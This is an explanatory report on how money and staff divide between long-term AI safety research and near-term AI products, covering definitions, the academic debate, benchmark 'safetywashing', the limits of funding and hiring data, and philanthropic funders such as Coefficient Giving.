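# Funding and hiring for long-term AI safety research and near-term AI products

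## What do "long-term" and "near-term" AI research mean?

Long-term artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is meant to prevent severe harm from AI systems more capable than today's, including the loss of human control over them. Product work is the research, engineering and sales meant to improve or sell AI products within months to a couple of years, such as building a chatbot feature that customers will use next month. Much AI research fits neither description. Exploratory research, for example, has no planned product and may or may not concern safety.

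Several kinds of organisation do this work or pay for it. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models, sell products and employ safety researchers. Nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety do research without a product to sell. Universities work on both safety and general AI, and train many of the people the other organisations hire. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models and advise officials. Funders include public agencies, wealthy individuals and foundations. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

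These groups overlap a lot. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) has authors at several universities, Microsoft Research and a private company, who between them acknowledge support from the US National Science Foundation, Coefficient Giving, OpenAI and Google. Anyone who counts such a project under a single kind of organisation has to choose which one.

### Three distinctions

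People use "long-term" in at least three senses. Sometimes they mean that the research addresses harm from future systems instead of present ones. Sometimes they mean that the work will take years to pay off, if it ever does. And sometimes they just mean safety research, as opposed to research on capability (what AI systems can do). Five examples show how easily work can be long-term in one sense but not another.

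| Work | Whose harm? | When does it pay off? | What is it for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | Present and future systems | Mostly exploratory | Mostly safety |
| Fairness audit: checking whether a system treats groups of people differently | Present systems | Soon, on a system in use | Safety, on a broad definition |
| Test for dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons | The newest systems and their successors | Soon, often before a release | Safety |
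| New model architecture | No particular harm | Exploratory at first, in products later | Capability |
| Chatbot feature | No particular harm | Within months | Product |

Some of these placements are debatable. Interpretability appears on both sides of the first column because two research communities want it for different reasons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI ethics researchers study how to explain automated decisions, while AI safety researchers look more at monitoring and controlling what a model does.

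Whether a fairness audit counts as safety research depends on the definition. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a "Catastrophic Conception" of the field, which covers only or mainly catastrophic harm from future systems and so excludes a fairness audit. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found a great deal of safety work on present systems and argued for a definition broad enough to include it. Paper classifiers also tend to use broad definitions. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), for example, counts work on bias and explainability but excludes general improvements in accuracy.

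These distinctions matter when describing which way the field is moving. A company that closes a group working on new architectures has cut exploratory research, but its safety research may be as large as before. A company that hires people to test each new model for weapons knowledge has added safety staff whose work is useful within weeks. Both companies could be said to have shifted to the near term, but in different senses, so an outsider would learn very little from that description.

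### The academic debate

The debate over near-term and long-term AI began as a disagreement about harm. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists", who wanted attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted it to go to the possibility of radically transformative AI later on. Baum traced the split to the failure of early predictions of human-level machines, after which most researchers turned to narrow systems and came to see talk of the far future as a threat to their respectability. The success of deep learning and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* revived the debate. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 that fears of superintelligence distracted from discrimination by systems already in use. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared such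 fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Baum proposed dividing the field by purpose instead of by time. "Societalists" want AI developed for its effects on society, and "intellectualists" want it developed for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who care about society could then cooperate on social norms among AI researchers, technical work that helps at any level of capability, and policy. He advised them to emphasize near-term problems, since researchers and officials already care about those, and he expected the resulting norms to last as the technology advanced. His evidence that the norms would last is mostly analogy, for instance with norms against slavery and racism. His scheme also has an odd gap, since neither label fits a team that builds a product because customers will pay for it.

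In a short 2019 commentary, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that it is a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected. They recommended that each side take the other's work seriously. They argued that people worried about the long term should follow present work because research directions, policies and collaborations formed now could shape later outcomes. People worried about privacy or biased algorithms could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. But a connection between present and future problems can also mislead. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that a safety technique that works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security.

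The sharpest contribution came from Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, who attacked the vocabulary itself. They found four separate dimensions under the two words:

- capabilities: current AI systems, or much more advanced ones
- impacts: immediate effects on society, or effects far in the future
- certainty: well-understood problems, or speculative ones
- extremity: effects of every size, or only the very large

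Each is a matter of degree, and writers mix them freely. One guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by when society faces them and long-term issues by how advanced the technology is. This confusion can lead to mistaken arguments. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, tried to rebut Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument never depended on its coming soon. Researchers can also overlook whole subjects. If today's algorithms made injustice permanent, that would be a long-term impact of a near-term capability, and neither camp has an obvious reason to study it.

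Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to say which dimension they mean, state the beliefs behind their priorities, and find out why others chose differently. Some of those differences are moral, such as whether people alive today deserve special consideration. Others are empirical, such as how fast AI will progress or whether anyone can usefully work on a danger before it arrives. Their analysis holds up well, but all four of their dimensions describe the problem being studied. None covers how soon the research itself earns money, which is the distinction that matters most inside a company.

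Another proposal, *Bridging the Gap* (2021), borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a policy but not on the reasons for it. Judging by publications, the two sides, now usually called "AI safety" and "AI ethics", still mostly work separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field.

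Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of 3,555 AI ethics and safety papers as "disengaged" from the other field. Only 59 papers did what they call critical bridging, and 32 attacked the other field outright. The 95.4% figure probably overstates the hostility. The ethics papers came from two ethics conferences and the safety papers from an earlier collection and the output of 35 labs and researchers, so some of the separation comes from the sampling. A paper also counts as disengaged if it simply sticks to a narrow technical problem. A language model scored the papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's own labels agreed with it only moderately until they read its explanations and revised some of their judgements.

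### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Some work is hard to classify as long-term or near-term because its category changes after it is finished. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

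RLHF began as alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, wanted it as a foundation for more ambitious plans to supervise systems that people cannot easily check, since those plans needed the same machinery. He also thought it would be hard to make progress on the difficult problems before the basic solution was working. An OpenAI team finished a first version for language models in 2019. A follow-up paper brought the method close to production quality, colleagues began to apply it commercially, and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT.

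In the comments on Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, soon after ChatGPT appeared, he and a critic debated whether RLHF was a contribution to safety or to the product. The critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and estimated the effect at roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, but he was willing to accept an increase of 2–5% once he learned that the critic was counting all AI investment, which the critic put at $200–500 billion a year. Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed the most advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed that ChatGPT had brought it forward by eight to sixteen weeks.

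Nobody measured any of this. The main question was whether ordinary training on good example conversations would have produced a chatbot about as easy to sell as one trained with RLHF. Christiano believed it would. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an attempt to do without RLHF, and he thought its erratic behaviour made it commercially hopeless. However, he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

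Christiano did not regard all RLHF work as alignment work. He wanted researchers to show that each project addressed a real failure. A count of OpenAI's safety researchers in 2018 would rightly have included his team, because such a count classifies people by the purpose of their work. A list of people whose work contributed to OpenAI's later revenue would also include them.

### "Safetywashing"

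Capability work can also pass for safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a paper led from the Center for AI Safety, tried to measure how easily this happens by examining safety benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report progress. The researchers worried that a developer could train a bigger model and advertise the resulting rise in its "safety" scores as safety research.

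Ren and colleagues started with a table *B* of scores for 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the benchmarks on the same scale, they found the direction along which the models differed most, the first principal component *PC₁*. A model's capabilities score is its position along that direction, (*B* · *PC₁*)ᵢ for model *i*. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed, from −100% for exact reversal to 100% for a perfect match. Capability benchmarks agreed with one another at 67.5% on average, so a "safety" benchmark above that level looked much like another capability test. They treated agreement below 40% as low.

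Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with model capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) correlated weakly and negatively with capability, at between −28% and −43%. More capable models did clearly worse on sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's opinion, with a correlation of −66.8%. The choice of formula alone could determine the result. Two common measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, correlated with accuracy at 95.5% and 20.1% on the same questions.

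Ren and colleagues suggested three reasons this happens. Work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher gets the safety label by association, companies want good publicity, and applicants want grants. They didn't measure how common each is. They recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, that designers look for properties that don't improve with scale alone, and that developers claim safety progress only where safety has improved more than capability would predict. A property that correlates highly with capability can still be important, as truthfulness is, but it will probably improve anyway, so safety money spent on it achieves less.

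The models in that study are long out of date, but later work has mostly supported its central point while complicating it. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more with capability than with scores on other tests of the same thing, and this broad pattern held for models from before and after October 2024. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and whether they refuse harmless ones, were clear exceptions.

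*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In one test, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test under the headline metric, but 0.16 under another metric. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the headline metric. So even a careful reader of safety scores cannot always tell whether they reflect progress in safety or in general capability, and someone sorting grants or papers by title has less information.

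### What each kind of evidence measures

Grant records sort work by the purpose the funder describes, and specialist AI safety funders mostly have future systems in mind. The records may list commitments (money promised) or disbursements (money paid out). Headcounts of safety researchers are also based on purpose, usually judged from a person's employer or team. Company accounts and investment totals give overall amounts that combine safety, capability and product work.

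Hiring data come closest to measuring payoff. Go-to-market roles, such as sales, marketing and helping customers adopt a product, are clearly product work, but an advert for a research engineer often doesn't make clear the work's purpose or time horizon. Paper counts are based on topic, so under a broad definition of AI safety, a fairness audit and a study of losing control of AI count equally. Companies' own publications give some view of the exploratory research they choose to release.

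## Which data show where money and people go, and what do they miss?

Nobody keeps a full record of how money and researchers divide between long-term AI safety and AI products, so analysts have to use records made for other purposes. US charities file tax returns because the law requires it, companies advertise jobs to fill them, and some funders publish their grants partly so that applicants know what to ask for.

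| Source | What it records | Unit | Typical delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant databases | Grants from particular funders | One grant | A few months, sometimes far longer | Private grants, and funders that publish nothing |
| Funders' statements | Totals and plans, on the funder's own definition | Dollars promised, paid or "directed" | Days to months | Often no list of grants to check the total against |
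| US nonprofit tax filings | Yearly income, spending and grants | One organisation's financial year | One to three years | The original donor, if the money came through an intermediary |
| Company accounts | Revenue, costs and research spending | One company's quarter or year | Weeks to months, but many private companies publish none | Safety work, which rarely has its own line |
| Investment databases | Money raised from investors | One funding round | Days after an announcement | What the company spends the money on, and when |
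| Staff lists | Current employees | One person | Until someone updates the page | Part-time work, and what each person does |
| Job postings | Vacancies | One advert | Almost none | Departures, and hires made without an advert |
| Publication databases | Papers, authors and their employers | One paper | Months to years after the research | Unpublished work, and the effort behind each paper |

### Money

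Grant databases give the most detail. According to its announcement, *EA Funds has a public grants database*, the EA Funds database lists the fund, a project summary, the grantee and the amount for each grant. EA Funds is a group of charitable funds. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, made small grants for AI safety and related causes until it closed in August 2026.

The Long-Term Future Fund's database covers public grants only. In a 2023 report on the fund, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 grants worth $12.16 million, and 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, had asked to stay out of the public reports. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from an online platform for funding charitable projects, found a similar gap over the fund's whole life. The database listed 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while EA Funds' payout chart showed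 823 worth $35.5 million. The two matched to the dollar for 2025, so the missing grants belong to other years, and anyone using the database to compare 2025 with an earlier year could understate the earlier one.

Manifund's database *Trace* combines more than twenty sources, including tax filings and funders' own lists, and by November 2026 it covered $3.5 billion of AI safety funding. AI assigns most of its cause labels, and Manifund enters its own guesses for funders that don't report their giving. Those guesses can make up nearly all of a funder's total. For example, *Trace* itemises only 9% of the money it attributes to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The fund made $1.75 million of grants through its Manifund account in 2025, but that is only one of its channels, and Manifund estimated its overall giving that year at $15 million. The estimate may well be more accurate than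 the itemised total, but year-to-year changes in it would mostly reflect changes in Manifund's guess.

Tax filings are slower. US nonprofits report their finances on a public return called Form 990, or 990-PF for private foundations. The return is due four and a half months after the financial year ends, and organisations can get a six-month extension. Candid, a nonprofit that compiles grant records, says in its *Grants data fact sheet* that a return can then take six months to two years to reach its database. In the worst case, a grant paid in January 2025 would not appear there until November 2028.

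The name on a tax return can also mislead, because some funders, such as Coefficient Giving, generally recommend grants for other bodies to pay. Its *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions* lists several of these bodies, including the Good Ventures Foundation and donor-advised funds (charity accounts from which donors recommend grants) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. Someone who searched tax records for "Coefficient Giving" would miss much of its grantmaking. Funders that share data directly with Candid can appear as "Anonymous Funder". They can also submit one total for a whole subject and region, which Candid enters as a single grant, according to its *Share your grants data*.

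Funders' own statements come out sooner, but it is often unclear what they cover. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has published two figures for 2025, over $60 million and over $75 million. Manifund interprets the smaller figure as Longview's giving to AI safety and the larger as its giving to all causes. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, announced in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience". By November it had published no list of recipients, so outsiders could not tell how much was for long-term safety.

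Company accounts and investment databases matter because most product work happens inside companies and doesn't appear in grant records. They are good for estimating overall scale, but money raised in one funding round may pay for several years of salaries and computing. Some support isn't cash. In October 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. Adding that figure to cash grants would mean accepting NVIDIA's own valuation.

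### People and papers

Even a small organisation's staff can be hard to count. In autumn 2026 Manifund found three figures for BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety: 18 people listed on its website, "a global team of 20" on the same page, and 15 in a September post by its chief executive. BlueDot was growing fast, so each figure may have been right when it was written.

Whether to count support staff makes a larger difference. Coefficient Giving had 217 employees, 119 of whom worked on grants, including 43 on AI teams. Manifund added a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff and counted 75. Either figure is reasonable, depending on whether the aim is to count the people who choose AI grants or to measure all the labour the programme takes. Anyone estimating headcount for the whole field has to make the same choice for every organisation.

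Job postings describe the work in some detail and are quick to collect, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has used them to study AI companies. But they are a poor guide to how fast a single organisation is growing. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), its head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that the team was "hiring aggressively". On 15 October, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles, though it still took general expressions of interest. One advert can also cover several jobs. Schmidt Sciences, a research foundation, used a single posting to recruit up to three AI fellows, and that posting did not appear on its main job board.

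Publication databases are the broadest of these sources because they cover universities and companies across the world. But they count a short paper by one student the same as a project that took a large team a year. They also omit research that companies don't publish, and whether a paper is counted under safety or another topic depends on the classifier.

### Recurring errors

The most common error with funding data is to treat money committed as money paid out. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and approved more than $750 million in grant agreements, but had paid out nearly $200 million, according to press coverage that Manifund cites. The same month, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety, to be spent over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. Counting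 the full sum in 2026 would overstate that year's spending several times over.

Cancelled grants explain little of this gap, at least at the largest funder. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, over 99.5% of the grants it conditionally approves receive funding. Most of the gap comes from timing. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for US nonprofits other than universities and 76 days for universities abroad, so a grant approved in November could easily be paid in the next calendar year. Multi-year awards have a bigger effect than these delays. Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million for Epoch AI over three years, all of which counts as committed in 2026.

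Regranting creates a different problem, because two funders can correctly report the same dollar. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 as three years of general support, and by November 2026 BlueDot had made $9.15 million of grants, almost all of them in 2026. BlueDot has other donors, so an outsider can't tell how much of the $9.15 million came from Coefficient, but adding the two organisations' totals probably counts some of it twice. Manifund acknowledges such overlaps in its own table and doubts that they change the overall picture. That seems right while Coefficient is so much larger than the other funders, but the assumption would be less safe in a count of small funders, many of which pay into one another's grant rounds. Counting money at only one point, either when it leaves the original donor or when it reaches the people who will spend it, avoids the double counting.

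The most common mistake with staffing data is to confuse a stock with a flow. A staff list shows a stock, the number of people employed on a given day. Job adverts show part of a flow, the arrivals and departures that change that number. In November 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was advertising 15 jobs, two of them (13%) in AI resilience. That small share doesn't show how much the team could grow. It had only three publicly named members, so filling both jobs would enlarge that group by two thirds.

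Counts and shares can also move in opposite directions, so accurate figures can support opposing accounts of the same company. Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers among 500 researchers and 1,000 employees. Two years later it has 60 among 600 researchers and 3,000 employees. Its safety staff has grown by a fifth, its safety share of research is still 10%, and its safety share of all employees has fallen from 5% to 2%.

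Labels can mislead in all of these sources. Schmidt Sciences lists 11 people under "AI & Advanced Computing", but Manifund estimates that the equivalent of two work on safety, since much of the foundation's AI programme aims to speed up AI or apply it to good ends. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" includes defences against biological threats and the effects of AI on young people. The only way to find out what a label covers is to read descriptions of the individual grants and jobs. That has become harder at Coefficient, which wrote a short public summary of most grants from 2012 until mid-2025 and then stopped.

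### Three totals for one funder

Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 have at least three defensible totals.

| Total | What it includes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| $324.3 million | 189 grants in the public database of its Navigating Transformative AI fund | Unpublished grants, and AI work paid for by other funds |
| $409.3 million | The same grants, plus 43 worth $85.0 million from its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund | Unpublished grants |
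| $351 million | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building, from its own statement | Apparently, grants for AI policy |

The two database totals are Manifund's, from October 2026. The $409.3 million is too broad in one respect, because some of the work supported by the second fund has little to do with AI. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes that fund as supporting work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, including research fellowships, career support and projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. Some of this work does bring people into AI safety.

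Leaving out the second fund also creates a problem, because grants about AI can have a more general label. In February 2025 Coefficient recommended $4.1 million over two years for Epoch AI. Longterm Wiki's copy of the record, *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, has the tag "Global Catastrophic Risks", although the description places the grant under risks from advanced AI.

The $351 million figure comes from Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post. It may include grants missing from the database, but the post doesn't list the grants that make up the total. The post also names only three kinds of work, none of which is policy.

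It is tempting to subtract $324.3 million from $351 million and conclude that $26.7 million of grants are missing from the database. That works only if the two figures cover the same kinds of work. Let *P* be the grants in the AI fund that the statement excludes, such as those for policy. Let *F* be the field-building grants from the second fund that the statement includes, and *U* the unpublished grants. In millions of dollars, and ignoring differences in dating:

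351 = 324.3 − *P* + *F* + *U*, so *U* = 26.7 + *P* − *F*

The unpublished amount is $6.7 million if *P* is 40 and *F* is 60, but $86.7 million if *P* is 80 and *F* is 20. Coefficient has published neither *P* nor *F*, so we can't tell from the three totals how much the database leaves out.

The evidence of missing grants is better for 2026. Manifund names three large awards that were absent from the AI fund's database: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million for the research group Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Together they come to at least $240 million, about as much as the $240.6 million the database listed for the year up to mid-October.

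Many of these gaps should close. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says the organization will publish the "vast majority" of its grants, typically within a few months. Staff sometimes wait for the grantee to announce the grant first, and in rare cases they withhold a grant for safety or privacy. Open Philanthropy's older *Our process for publishing grant pages* also mentions delays while staff worked through a backlog. Late entries are dated by when the grant was made, so a grant made in November 2025 and published the following spring raises the total for 2025.

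Totals can also fall. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 dropped from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants. Both kinds of revision make it risky to compare a recent year with an older one, since there has been more time to add grants to the older year's total. A fairer comparison would use saved copies of the database to take each year's total the same number of months after that year ended.

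Of the three totals, only the database total can be broken down into individual grants. Coefficient's own figure is better for comparing years, as long as Coefficient keeps the same three categories. Coefficient also makes equity investments in AI and biosecurity companies, and a list of grants would not normally show these. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that Coefficient has promised the resulting shares to a malaria charity.

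### Testing a claim of a "shift"

To show that money or people have shifted towards products or towards safety, a comparison must use the same definition at the start and end of the period. Manifund's summary table lists $409 million for Coefficient in 2025 and an expected $1 billion for 2026. The 2025 figure is the total of published AI and catastrophic-risk grants, while the 2026 figure is the amount a staff member announced that Coefficient plans to allocate to catastrophic risks. Both figures are useful, but dividing one by the other doesn't give a growth rate.

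The organizations counted also have to stay the same. If a set of job adverts gains a company with a large sales force, the share of sales jobs will rise even if no company has changed its hiring. *Trace* has the same problem when used to measure growth, because its totals rise whenever Manifund adds a funder that was already giving.

Showing that funding or hiring has changed also requires data from at least two dates, so a single careers page or staff list is usually not enough. More dates are better, because one large grant or hiring round can dominate a year's figures.

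Finally, a claim about safety's share should state the denominator, which might be a company's researchers, all its employees, its spending, or all AI papers. In the invented company above, safety kept its share of research but became a smaller part of the business as the rest grew, so readers can't judge a critic's claim without knowing which share the critic means.

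## Who pays for AI safety research outside the companies?

Philanthropists provide most of the identifiable money for AI safety research outside companies, and Coefficient Giving distributes more of it than all the other large funders combined. Governments also fund some research, but much of the spending they label as AI safety goes to testing models or defending against attacks.

### From 2015 to 2024

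In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk responded by committing $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) describes the first grants, which followed that summer. FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. One project was about keeping the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others were about autonomous weapons, the economic effects of AI, and getting AI systems to explain their decisions. Many people would now classify some of these as near-term AI ethics, so the amount of "long-term" funding in 2015 depends on how strictly one classifies the grants.

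Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, entered the field through the same programme. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2015) lists its contribution as $1,186,000. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who are still Coefficient Giving's main donors. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the field had few researchers to fund and no clear strategy, so the early money went mainly to training and new research centres. A $250,000 grant in 2019 supported a student side project that grew into MATS, a research training programme. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 at a time.

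An early version of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, an analysis of public grant data, collects several older estimates that give a rough idea of the field's size. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total spending at about $9 million in 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million in 2019, counting only money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. If both are right, spending at least quadrupled in two years.

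The FTX Future Fund promised a much bigger increase in funding. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched it in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, across several causes in its first year. By September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). The later version of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that about $32 million went to AI safety between February and August.

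FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). The bankruptcy process also forced many grantees paid after 11 August to return the money. Open Philanthropy later said that the collapse left a sizable gap in funding for work on AI risks. It was poorly placed to fill that gap because its own available assets had fallen by half and then recovered only half of the loss.

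Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023, down from about $73 million in 2022, according to the two versions of the *Overview*. The fall in its assets may explain part of this, but its yearly totals also vary because it often makes large multi-year grants. In 2021, for example, it gave one research centre $11 million for the next five years. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) described its AI safety teams as short of staff time more than money.

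The *Overview* puts grants for AI safety in 2024 at $111.2 million, including $63.6 million (57%) from Open Philanthropy, $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million from OpenAI to outside researchers. The total is probably too low, because it counts $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, out of $19.9 million in grants for all causes, whereas the fund's own chart shows $41 million for that year.

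### Coefficient Giving's expansion

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it said it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient's own figure for 2024 is not directly comparable with the $46 million for 2023, because it covers a different range of work and may include unpublished grants. Comparing the two would suggest that Coefficient's giving more than tripled in a year. The *Overview*, which took both years from the public grants database, shows a rise of only 38%.

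Confusingly, Coefficient Giving also reports $46 million for 2024, but this figure covers technical safety alone. Its technical safety giving rose to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. If "technical safety" means the same thing in both of Coefficient's series, giving to security and field-building together rose from $122 million to $194 million, and technical research accounted for about three fifths of the overall growth.

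All of these figures are commitments, some of them spread over two or three years, so the grantees' spending will rise more gradually.

Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for the expansion. First, it thinks AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, sooner than many experts used to expect. It cites rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents and the revenue growth of frontier AI companies. Second, it expects a wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it argues that money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

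The second argument is riskier. Coefficient admits it doesn't know how much new money will arrive, or when. If little arrives, its grantees will have larger payrolls but still depend on the same few donors. The first argument depends less on an accurate forecast, since Coefficient thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if powerful AI took much longer.

According to its chief executive's letter, Coefficient Giving concluded in early 2025 that more capable models had made safety experiments more practical, and that the field lacked funding and people more than promising research directions. Its technical team published a detailed call for proposals and simplified the approval process for it.

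Coefficient has since sped up grantmaking more widely. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff investigate more briefly and skip some steps, especially when a proposal is clearly good enough. They approved the first $10 million for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation about it. They also encourage existing grantees to propose larger budgets for computing and salaries. In September 2026, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

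A weak proposal is more likely to be approved when fewer people check each grant. But a slow funder can lose a good project to delay, and Coefficient offers no evidence on how the quality of its decisions has changed.

Coefficient seems not to have expected such a large increase. In March 2026 its chief executive wrote that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some teams would work on creating organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. Six months later, Coefficient expected to commit almost three times as much as in 2025.

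### The other funders

Manifund's bulletin of November 2026 gives figures for 13 funders. Amounts are in millions of US dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | A staff member's statement about catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target in hiring material that Longview has since removed |
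| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The most it plans to give, across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | A target in a job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
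| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants so far, projected over the year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Estimate from Jan Beckers' multi-year commitment |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donations so far, projected over the year |
| Transformative AI Fund and its predecessor | 1.2 | 4 | Money the predecessor had left |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Longview advises donors and runs some funds of its own. In 2023 it expected to advise on more than $10 million of giving. It directed more than twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, so it has grown quickly even if it misses its $200 million target. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, has more unusual interests within AI safety, including the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced AIs. Astralis focuses on Asia and Europe. It pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses money from governments,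 major AI companies and those companies' employees.

Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, mainly supports academics. Its 2025 figure comes from a programme of 27 research projects. It issued three calls for safety proposals in 2026 but had announced no winners by November.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for other donors, using a method called the S-process. Evaluators rank the applications, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. In the 2025 round, twelve evaluators across three tracks worked for a single donor, Jaan Tallinn, who helped found Skype and FLI. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of them, including Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who measured the divide between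 AI ethics and AI safety.

In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor. According to Manifund, the main round recommended $63.13 million for 114 organisations, with $34.10 million to come from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. The fund had predicted $14–28 million. Most of the extra money went to the Freedom Track, which received $31.22 million, compared with an estimate of $2–4 million. The general-purpose Main Track received $13.49 million, within the $10–20 million range in the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

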